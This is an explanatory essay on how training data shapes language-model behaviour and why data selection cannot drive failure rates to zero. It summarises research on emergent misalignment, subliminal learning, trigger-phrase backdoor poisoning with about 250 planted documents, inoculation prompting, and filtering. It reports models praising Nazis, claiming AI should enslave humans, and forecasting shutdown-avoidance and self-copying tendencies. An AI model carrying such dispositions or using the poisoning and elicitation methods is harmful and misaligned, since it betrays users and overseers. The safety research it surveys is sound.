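In 2025, Jan Betley of Truthful AI, a non-profit research group, and his colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and several other models to write insecure code. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the dataset had 6,000 requests for code, each followed by an answer with a security flaw. Nothing in the dataset labelled the code as insecure. The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code, but it also sometimes praised the Nazis or declared that AI should enslave humans when asked questions unrelated to programming. Betley and his colleagues called this "emergent misalignment".

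Such answers made up 20 per cent of responses to eight selected questions and 5.9 per cent of responses to a larger set. Ordinary GPT-4o almost never gave them. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the researchers picked the eight questions for their interesting answers, so the lower figure is the better estimate.

In one control dataset, the assistant wrote secure code for the same tasks. In another, it gave the same insecure answers, but the user had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset made the models broadly misaligned. Since the insecure code in the second control was identical, the difference had to come from the request. Betley and colleagues reasoned that a well-meaning assistant might write flawed code for a teacher, whereas hiding flaws from an unsuspecting user suggests bad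 intentions.

Training on the teaching version can still cause some misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching version and then phrased the test questions in similar language about preparing a class. The model gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time, while a model trained on secure code almost never did. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3 per cent.

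### Replications and rival explanations

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, using 240 prompts. Any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, so they compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code. The effect reappeared in GPT-4o, but only two open models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters), showed it in both training runs. Three others showed it in one run.

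Misalignment usually appeared late, after the model had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have kept at least 90 per cent of the coding skill with no detectable misalignment. But to know when to stop, a developer needs a test that detects the misalignment, and the teaching experiment shows that a standard test can easily miss it.

The contrast between the insecure and teaching datasets did not appear in a smaller model. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on both. The rate of misaligned answers ranged from 1.8 to 5.2 per cent with insecure code and from 4.5 to 8.0 per cent with the teaching version. This is weak evidence against the original result in GPT-4o, because Schreiber and Goldstein found no consistent effect in any model below 200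 billion parameters.

Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, favours an explanation based on persona selection. An assistant that is kind in every other way but sabotages Python code is a strange character, and pretraining text contains few like it. Generally malicious characters are more common there and would write the same code, so the code more likely comes from one of them. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarizes work by other researchers, who found that broad misalignment is also a more stable solution for the network, with a lower loss. Neither account easily explains why the fine-tuned GPT-4o still gave decent answers most of the time.

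*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* offers a simpler explanation, that fine-tuning strips away the model's inhibitions and returns it to something closer to the original text predictor. A comparison from the original study by Betley and colleagues counts against this. Models fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests gave malicious answers to innocent questions, such as "What's your wish?", much less often than the models trained on insecure code.

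Nadaf looked for the persona inside the model by comparing its internal activity on the same text when a prompt described the speaker as reckless and when it described the speaker as cautious. This gave him a small set of directions that existed before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. But blocking the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so he may have blocked more than the persona. In November 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* still described the cause as an open question, because the evidence for each account comes from different data, models and training set-ups.

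### Ninety harmless facts

A careful filter could remove insecure code because the code is bad. Betley and colleagues then tried data with nothing bad in it. They wrote 90 questions and answers that matched details of Adolf Hitler's life, without naming him or mentioning politics. In one, the assistant named Wagner as its favourite composer. All 90 answers used a distinctive format, and the researchers mixed them with 3,000 ordinary examples.

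Dubiński and colleagues report that the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 answered "Hitler" 31 per cent of the time when asked its name in the distinctive format. It also gave misaligned answers to 11 per cent of general questions in that format, but behaved normally without it.

The inference resembles the one that let models identify Paris from its distances to other cities. If each fact is true of one person in ten and the facts are independent, ten facts fit about one person in ten billion. Real facts are correlated, since people who like Wagner are more likely to be German, but 90 are still more than enough to single out one person. The model can connect the facts because it learned that person's biography in pretraining.

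A human reviewer might recognize Hitler from such a list. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Evans said the method also worked with US presidents, including early ones who appear far less often in online text. A model may have learned about many people whom no reviewer would recognize.

Harmless data can make a model misaligned even when it doesn't point to a particular person. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers expressing unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became somewhat misaligned, while a control model trained on popular tastes did not. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) studies a case developers could easily encounter, in which deliberately training a model to take one narrow stance gives it a broader ideology.

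### Preferences hidden in numbers

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a model picks up a trait from data that doesn't even contain clues to it. A teacher model with some trait, such as a preference for owls, writes sequences of numbers. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student often comes to prefer owls too. Evans told Qureshi that the effect was strongest when teacher and student came from the same base model.

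A short calculation suggests why shared origin matters. Let both models start from the parameters θ₀, and let the trait shift the teacher's parameters by a small amount v. The teacher's outputs then change by about Jv, where the matrix J records how sensitive the outputs are to each parameter. One small training step towards those outputs, with step size η, moves the student by ηJᵀJv. The part of this movement that lies along v is proportional to

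vᵀ(ηJᵀJv) = η‖Jv‖² ≥ 0

So imitating the teacher on any input, even numbers, either moves the student towards the trait or leaves it where it was. A student with a different origin has a different J, so this guarantee doesn't apply. The calculation doesn't show how large the effect is, and it could be negligible.

The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, gave the teacher its trait through a system prompt and trained students on 10,000 number sequences. They used LoRA, which reduces the resources needed for fine-tuning by leaving the original parameters alone and learning a small correction to them. The correction's rank limits how complicated it can be. Students picked up the teacher's preferences best at intermediate ranks and not at all when the researchers trained every parameter.

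The effect also depended on the student's prompt. At the best rank, a Qwen model trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers, up from 9 per cent before training. When it answered without the system prompt it had seen in training, the figure was 13 per cent.

These results suggest that subliminal learning is a smaller practical problem than it first seemed, at least for open models. It's unclear whether they apply to the OpenAI models in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Evans also says that similar effects occur in tiny neural networks, so LoRA is unlikely to be the full explanation.

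### About 250 planted documents

Someone who wants to corrupt a model can plant documents on the public web and wait for a developer to collect them. Researchers used to assume that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models much harder to corrupt. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

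The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens.

The percentage of planted documents matters so little partly because an attacker can choose a phrase that appears nowhere else in the corpus. The planted documents then supply every example of what follows that phrase, and adding clean text that lacks the phrase provides no counterexamples. If the phrase already occurred a million times, 250 more occurrences would barely change the frequencies of what follows it.

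Training is gradual, and Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on the planted text, which would explain why one document is not enough. In a related experiment, the attack needed more planted documents overall when each update contained more of them, which fits this idea. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the planted behaviour in that experiment.

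The result covers a simple response to a rare trigger, in models that are small by current standards. An attacker who wanted to change a model's answers to ordinary questions would have to counteract all the existing text about them. Souly and colleagues also found that the number of planted examples mattered far more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, where the examples taught a model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger.

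### Good data that hides the bad

The same reasoning applies to bad data that nobody planted. Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing bad data with good data can hide the misalignment it causes instead of removing it. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes with an undisclosed poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions. But when a question mentioned boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

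They also mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful chats. Even when 90 per cent of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time in the standard test. With a system prompt that told it to format its answer as Python, the rate was 25 per cent, and it was still 22 per cent when only a fifth of the examples were insecure code. The ordinary chats taught the model how to behave in a chat, but taught it little about behaving well in a setting that looked like code.

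Training on good data afterwards worked better. After the model was trained on 10,000 helpful chats, its rate of misaligned answers with the Python prompt had fallen to 0.41 per cent, though this was about ten times the rate without the prompt.

### When removing bad text backfires

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reported that filtering toxic text out of the training data made a model less likely to write such text but also worse at recognizing it.

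In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether some toxic text in pretraining could make toxicity easier to control later. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on the same 20 billion tokens of clean web text. They added different amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for offensive posts, up to a quarter of the total. The table shows the models' toxicity scores on one test, from 0 to 100, before and after applying several methods to reduce toxicity.

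| Method | Clean data only | 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferences | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The model trained partly on 4chan data was more toxic than the model trained without it before any intervention, but less toxic after every intervention. Steering, which gave the largest gains, finds a direction in the model's internal activity that tracks toxicity and pushes the activity away from it as the model writes. The benefit of toxic data peaked when it made up about 10 per cent of the training data, then shrank.

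Li and colleagues attribute this to how separately a model represents toxicity from other concepts. A network must represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions it uses for them overlap. If the toxicity direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the direction for some harmless concept, pushing activity one unit away from toxicity also shifts it by 0.8 units along the harmless direction. With a cosine of 0.2, the side effect is a quarter as large. In toy networks, a concept overlapped less with others as its share of the training data grew. In the real models, simple classifiers applied to the internal activity detected toxicity about one percentage point better after training on 4chan. That gain seems too small to explain the whole effect.

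Strong steering also damaged the model trained on 4chan more, raising its loss on ordinary text from 2.62 to 3.23. The result with weak steering is better evidence for including 4chan data, since weak steering barely changed the loss and still beat medium steering of the clean model on both toxicity tests.

Removing unsafe text can also make a model easier to misuse. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of a web corpus, gave them safety training and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics. Harmful requests then succeeded 38.8 per cent of the time for the model trained on the original corpus and 43.8 per cent for the model trained on only its safest documents. Adding unsafe documents rewritten to explain the danger lowered the rate to 33.6 per cent, and also adding refusals and moral lessons lowered it to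 20 per cent.

The safest documents may have been worse training data in other ways, so the five-point rise is weak evidence by itself. It is consistent with later work by Sam and colleagues, in which a model trained only on safe text was the least safe right after pretraining. They also found that models trained on the rewritten unsafe material earlier separated safe from harmful text more cleanly in their internal activity. These results don't undermine filtering out dangerous facts, because a model can't use facts it has never learned.

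### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting changes what a model learns from bad examples without removing them. The developer adds an instruction to show the unwanted behaviour to the fine-tuning data, then leaves it out when people use the model. Tan and colleagues first tried this on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, GPT-4.1 learned to use capitals but kept answering in English. It used capitals less reliably than when it was trained without the instruction.

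The same method worked on emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code examples almost eliminated misaligned answers to other questions, and the model still learned to write insecure code. A more specific instruction, that the model's code often has a subtle error, also worked, while a placebo that closely resembled this instruction but left out the error did not. The teaching dataset in the original study seems to work the same way.

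Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the examples less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model. The loss function supports this. If a model gives the next token probability q, training raises that token's score in proportion to 1 − q. This factor is 0.99 for a Spanish word with a probability of 0.01, but only 0.1 if the instruction has already raised the probability to 0.9. They also tested an instruction that made sense only to a model that had learned an invented fact, and it worked only after they had taught the model that fact.

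A second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), from a different group, trained a model on answers that were both playful and brief. When the training instruction asked for brevity, the model became almost as playful as before but hardly brief at all. With some other pairs of traits, the instruction overshot and pushed the model away from the requested trait.

The unwanted behaviour can return when a prompt resembles the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues added "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the Hitler examples. In nine of ten training runs, this largely stopped the model from calling itself Hitler when it had no system prompt. When the prompt included the instruction, the model called itself Hitler nearly every time, compared with 31 per cent for models trained without the instruction. Even the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could trigger the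 behaviour.

Training on the model's own answers reduced this problem. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. When the instruction was restored, 11.6 per cent of its answers were misaligned if it had written the training answers itself, compared with 21.6 per cent if another model had written them. This matters because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts.

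### Judging documents together

Most filters assess one document at a time. This works for a laboratory protocol, where the dangerous detail is in the document, but not for the Hitler facts, because each one would pass any reasonable check. The same insecure code can also be harmful or fairly harmless as training data depending on the request, so a filter that scores only the answers couldn't tell the two cases apart.

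Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, tested such a filter in an invented medical world. Some documents described what a compound does, including its dangerous side effects. Others started from an outcome and named a compound that causes it. This second kind counted as harmful when the outcome was dangerous. The researchers removed every harmful document and trained a small model on the rest. After harmless fine-tuning, the model still answered 43 per cent of harmful requests, because it could work backwards from the warnings about side effects to the compounds that cause them.

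Removing the warnings as well reduced this almost to zero but also lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73 to 54 per cent. The researchers did better by keeping the warnings and inserting a short safety judgement after each passage, which taught the model to check its own writing. Harmful answers fell to 2.2 per cent, and accuracy on safe questions was 75 per cent.

Another approach is to use the model itself to examine the data. Subliminal learning, for example, depends on the few numbers where teacher and student would make different predictions, and a filter that only read the text could not find them. Nief and colleagues cite earlier work in which leaving those numbers out of the loss eliminated the effect.

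*Predictive Data Debugging*, from Goodfire, a company that sells tools for interpreting models, applies this idea to a whole dataset. Before training, Goodfire runs the data through a model and records which internal concepts the preferred answers would strengthen. Among about 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers used to train the open OLMo models, it found a group that rewarded complying with dangerous requests framed as fiction. Training on the dataset did make models more willing to answer harmful requests, and correcting the data prevented this.

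The underlying paper, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), also planted an unwanted trait in the data and compared four ways of suppressing it, including inoculation prompting and token filtering. The results agreed with earlier work, this time in a realistic post-training process. Goodfire could only partly fix some of the faults it found, including the model's habit of inventing web links.

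## Why choosing data changes probabilities without excluding behaviour

No choice of training data can bring the probability of an unwanted behaviour to exactly zero, because chance enters twice between the data and what a user sees. Training starts from random parameters and usually takes the data in random order, so the same dataset D can lead to many different models. Each model then draws its outputs at random from the probabilities it computes. If θ stands for the parameters of a finished model, the probability of behaviour b in context c is

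P(b | c, D) = Σ P(θ | D) × P(b | c, θ)

summed over all the models that training might have produced. The developer's choice of data changes how likely each of those models is. For the total to be zero, every one of them would have to give b a probability of exactly zero, and softmax does not allow that. Small probabilities add up over many uses, and users can look for contexts that raise them.

The total probability of misbehaviour can hide large differences between models. Suppose nine training runs in ten produce a model that misbehaves once in 10,000 uses, and the tenth produces one that misbehaves once in ten. The formula gives about 1 per cent, but neither kind of model misbehaves at that rate. A developer can find out which kind it has by running a hundred tests. Randomness in a model's outputs is harder to deal with, because a new output is sampled at every use.

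### Same data, different models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the starting parameters and other random choices. The copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, and 19.7 per cent on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary images hardly predicted its score on the pixelated ones.

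Ten copies of a system for detecting diabetic eye disease also performed similarly on photographs from the types of camera in the training data, but their performance varied more on photographs from a new type.

In language tasks the gap can be far wider. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) describes 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, that were fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another. All of them scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the standard test. But on questions that tested whether they knew that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent. The copies started from the same pretrained parameters and differed only in the starting values of a final layer and the order of the training examples.

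Data can greatly narrow this range. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers from 50 seeds to turn statements into questions. Every training question could be formed by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main auxiliary verb to the front. The two rules give different answers for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where only moving the main auxiliary produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The models also had to copy other statements word for word, and the researchers varied which statements they copied.

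When no copied statement had a clause in the middle like the one in the unicorn sentence, none of the 50 models learned the correct rule. When every copied statement had one, the models strongly favoured the correct rule. When only some did, the models that settled on a rule scored close to either 0 or 100 per cent on the new sentences, and the share of statements with such a clause changed how likely each outcome was.

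Observing an outcome in none of 50 runs is about the strongest evidence an experiment of this size can give that the training data exclude it. At 95 per cent confidence, that result is still compatible with a chance of almost 6 per cent per run.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found a similar split for a capability. They reset the last layers of a small Qwen model 80 times and trained each copy on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When the questions made up 5 per cent of the data, most copies scored near zero because they could not answer in the right format. At 10 per cent, some copies still scored near zero, while the rest scored at least 25 per cent, the score for guessing. Above 20 per cent, all 80 scored roughly 25 per cent or higher. The share of relevant data therefore changed a copy's chance of learning the skill,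 and averaging over the copies would have made the learning look gradual.

Other studies found much more agreement between runs. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs of models with 14 to 410 million parameters and found that training generally went similarly across seeds, apart from a few outliers. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found that how much models agreed with one political party varied fairly little across three seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of larger models grew more alike late in training, while those of smaller models never did. Predictions also agreed more reliably for common words than for rare ones.

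These results are consistent with each other if training runs produce the same behaviour in situations the data cover thoroughly and differ elsewhere. Many safety questions concern situations the data don't cover thoroughly. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of pretraining data accounted for 49 per cent of the variation in how often models' safeguards failed, but the individual pretraining run mostly determined which prompts got past them. A developer who retrains a model on the same data therefore needs to test it again.

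Some apparent differences between runs are only statistical noise. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments with insecure code, Llama 3.1 70B counted as inconsistent because one run just missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.051), although the effect was in the same direction in both runs. Llama 3.3 70B is a better example of real uncertainty, because insecure code made it slightly more misaligned than secure code did in one run and slightly less in the other.

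### Small probabilities and many uses

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Softmax makes each of these positive, so every possible answer has a nonzero probability, but that probability can be negligible. If each of 100 tokens had a probability of one in a million, the answer would have a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰⁰.

After training, many systems make some tokens impossible by discarding the least likely ones at each generation step, which sets their probability to exactly zero. This blocks particular words in particular places, but a model can usually express the same behaviour in other words. Softmax leaves that behaviour with a nonzero probability, which matters in practice only when it is large enough to produce failures, so someone has to measure it.

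Suppose a model misbehaves once in a million uses. Over ten million uses, we would expect ten failures, and the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 22,000. The most popular models handle far more uses than that. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people query language models billions of times a day. At one billion uses a day, the same rate would mean about 1,000 failures daily.

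Angell and colleagues put the same harmful questions to five safety-trained models many times, without any tricks in the wording. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the questions when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent when it answered each one 10,000 times. For the best of the five models, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful, and its mistakes could inflate these figures. If it wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000, about 63 per cent of the questions would appear to have a harmful answer even if the model never gave a harmful one. But the figure for the best model was only 17.9 per cent, so the judge wrongly flagged no more than about one in 50,000 of that model's answers. Unless the judge was much less accurate on the other models, its errors cannot explain most of the 74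 per cent.

Passing every test sets an upper limit on a model's likely failure rate, but the limit is often loose. Suppose a model passes 4,174 independent tests, the number of questions in Tice and colleagues' test of misaligned choices. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁴¹⁷⁴, which equals 0.05 when p is about 0.072 per cent. That is the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence, and a model with that failure rate would fail about 7,200 times in ten million uses. To support a claim of less than one failure in a million at the same confidence level, a developer would need about three million tests without a failure.

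Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because it assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Thousands of questions by one writer, in one format, may provide little more evidence than a few hundred varied ones.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

Developers can learn more from the same number of prompts by estimating how likely each one is to produce the behaviour, instead of recording a single pass or fail. Angell and colleagues estimated rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Their method samples from a model altered to make harmful answers more common, then corrects statistically for the alteration. Ordinary sampling would usually find no failures in 500 attempts. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording of a question could change the rate by several orders of magnitude, so the rate for one wording does not reliably predict the rate for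 another.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the probabilities of a behaviour on a small set of prompts to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set. If p is the highest probability found, −log p tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, and their method relies on this regularity.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces the behaviour with probability 10⁻⁸, and the worst of 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in prompts, the forecast is 10⁻² for 10,000 prompts and 10⁻¹ for 100,000. A behaviour that the first test would almost certainly have missed would then appear about one time in ten on the worst prompt, although the model has not changed.

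Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, the figure was 72 per cent, and about a third of the forecasts were too low.

They also applied the method to dispositions. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 system prompts and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of its highest probability of giving a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. When no prompt in the small set had pushed that probability above 0.5, the average error was 0.14. Developers most need a forecast in these cases, because nothing alarming appeared in the small test.

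The forecasts extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set and assumed that later prompts would be like earlier ones. People trying to break a model adapt their prompts to it, so their success rate could be much higher than the forecast.

### How context can undo a shift

Adding good examples cut misaligned choices from 45 to 9 per cent in Tice and colleagues' experiment. The odds of a misaligned choice fell from 0.82 (0.45/0.55) to 0.099 (0.09/0.91), a factor of 8.3. If the model updates like a Bayesian, a context 8.3 times as probable for a misaligned character as for an aligned one brings the rate back to 45 per cent.

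That factor is small enough that three independent clues, each twice as probable for the misaligned character, would almost supply it. The calculation is only an illustration, because it treats a rate measured over many questions as if it were the model's prior belief about its own character. Real contexts could have a much weaker or stronger effect.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turn the same idea into a theorem. They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved with weight α and one well behaved with weight 1 − α. A prompt changes the odds between them:

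new odds = [α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(prompt) / P₊(prompt)]

Here P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities that the bad and good sources would produce the prompt. A prompt that is much more probable under the bad source than under the good one can therefore outweigh a small α. Wolf and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, for any α above zero, some prompt makes the model behave almost as badly as the bad source.

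The required prompt length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. If each sentence of the prompt multiplies the odds of the behaviour by e^β on average, the main term in this length is log(1/α)/β sentences. Training that reduces α from one in a thousand to one in a million makes the behaviour a thousand times rarer at first, but only doubles this term.

The theorem requires a bad source that keeps behaving badly whatever the prompt and stays distinguishable from the good source as the text gets longer. Giving every sentence a positive probability is not enough to meet these conditions. For example, a model that occasionally writes a rude sentence and then apologizes for it may not contain such a source. Wolf and colleagues point out that any model can be split mathematically into a worse part and a better part, but those parts may not meet the conditions.

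They also could not extract the two sources from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B to show the unwanted trait and used it as a stand-in for the bad source. Text written by the copy shifted the original's behaviour roughly as the theory predicts, within a few sentences. This supports the theory for broad traits such as disagreeableness, which are common in ordinary text, but it is weaker evidence about behaviour that rarely appears in the training data.

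In the same experiments, β was about five times as large for the safety-trained model as for the pretrained one. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that training on human preferences may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out with a prompt. Seeding could have the same side effect if it teaches a model to separate good and bad characters more sharply, but nobody appears to have measured β in seeded models.

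### When a tiny probability is good enough

Missing knowledge can be a far stronger barrier than a shifted disposition. Suppose a procedure depends on details that amount to 200 bits of information, and a model knows none of them. Softmax still gives the correct answer a nonzero probability, but the chance that the model states every detail correctly is 2⁻²⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁻⁶⁰. Even with a trillion attempts every second since the Big Bang, the chance of a single success would be less than one in 10³⁰, which is small enough to ignore in practice.

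Prompts can't easily close this gap either. A prompt has to supply roughly 200 bits of information about the right answer to make it likely, so its writer must already have most of the answer or a document that contains it. Undoing the shift from 45 to 9 per cent takes only about three bits. Even raising a tendency that appears once in a million uses to even odds takes only about 20 bits, which a paragraph of well-chosen context could plausibly provide.

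The figure of 200 bits holds only if the model cannot infer the details, look them up or learn them in further training. If it can infer all but 20 bits from the remaining data, the chance of a correct guess rises from 10⁻⁶⁰ to about one in a million. A user who can check answers quickly could then find the right one by trying repeatedly. The number of bits also falls if several procedures would work or if approximate values are good enough.

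A model that knows the details but refuses to give them has no such protection, because a short phrase containing none of the details could get the model to reveal them. The calculation therefore supports filtering more strongly than it supports refusal training, but only if the filter has kept the details out.

### Limits outside the model

Engineers in other fields don't promise that the probability of failure is zero. Aviation authorities, for example, broadly accept an airliner design if engineers expect each type of catastrophic failure less than once in a billion flight hours. That is about 114,000 years, so engineers don't rely on test flights alone to demonstrate it. They combine the measured failure rates of individual parts with evidence that the parts do not all fail together.

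This is a good reply to anyone who rejects data selection only because it leaves some risk. It also shows that developers of language models still have no way to calculate a model's failure rate from the known failure rates of its parts, and that some users are looking for inputs that make it fail.

A developer can, however, put more reliable parts around the model. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that some limits should hold in every context, whereas ordinary alignment has to take context into account. They recommend controls on the data, training and finished system, because each kind of control has its own weaknesses. At the system level, separate programs can check the model's inputs and outputs and which actions it may take.

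If a model handles payments for a company, seeding its training data might make it less likely to send money to a stranger. If the payment software accepts only accounts on an approved list, a transfer to any other account fails however the model was trained and whatever it writes, unless the software has a flaw or somebody changes the list.

Free text is harder to control, because a program has to recognize a harmful answer in any wording. Developers often use another learned model as this checker, and its behaviour is uncertain in the same way. If the checker misses one harmful answer in 100 and its errors are independent of the model's, it reduces a failure rate of one in a million to one in 100 million. If the same unusual prompts cause both to fail, the improvement could be much smaller. Anyone who has downloaded the model's parameters can also run it without the checker.

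### Who has to prove what

When a developer calls its training data safe, the public still needs to know how the model behaves. A developer cannot establish that a model lacks a capability just by removing documents about the subject, or that it will behave well just by adding documents about good conduct. It is reasonable to expect the developer to provide the evidence, because it has the model, the data and the usage records, and it decides whether to release the model.

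Every language model, including harmless ones, has an above-zero probability of unwanted behaviour, so pointing this out gives no reason to prefer one model to another. A useful criticism identifies a context in which the failure rate is high, or shows that an attacker could restore the missing capability and would find it worth the effort. One convincing demonstration of the capability is enough to refute a claim that it is gone.

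For a filtered capability, the developer therefore has to try hard to elicit it from the finished model, with relevant documents in the prompt and, if outsiders will be able to train the model, after further training. For a disposition, the developer has to report a failure rate with an upper limit, both in situations like real use and in ones chosen to be difficult. The evidence applies only to the model tested.

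Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot give enough assurance, and they want a mathematical account of how training data shape behaviour. They acknowledge the opposing views that safety may not require such an account and that it may be out of reach.

No such account exists yet for large language models, so a developer can support a claim about the conditions it has tested but not about every possible condition. How much this matters depends on the harm. A rude reply once in a million uses is a nuisance, but usable help with a weapon at that rate would be intolerable in a system that answers a billion questions a day. Ruling out a rate that low would take far more than 4,174 clean tests.
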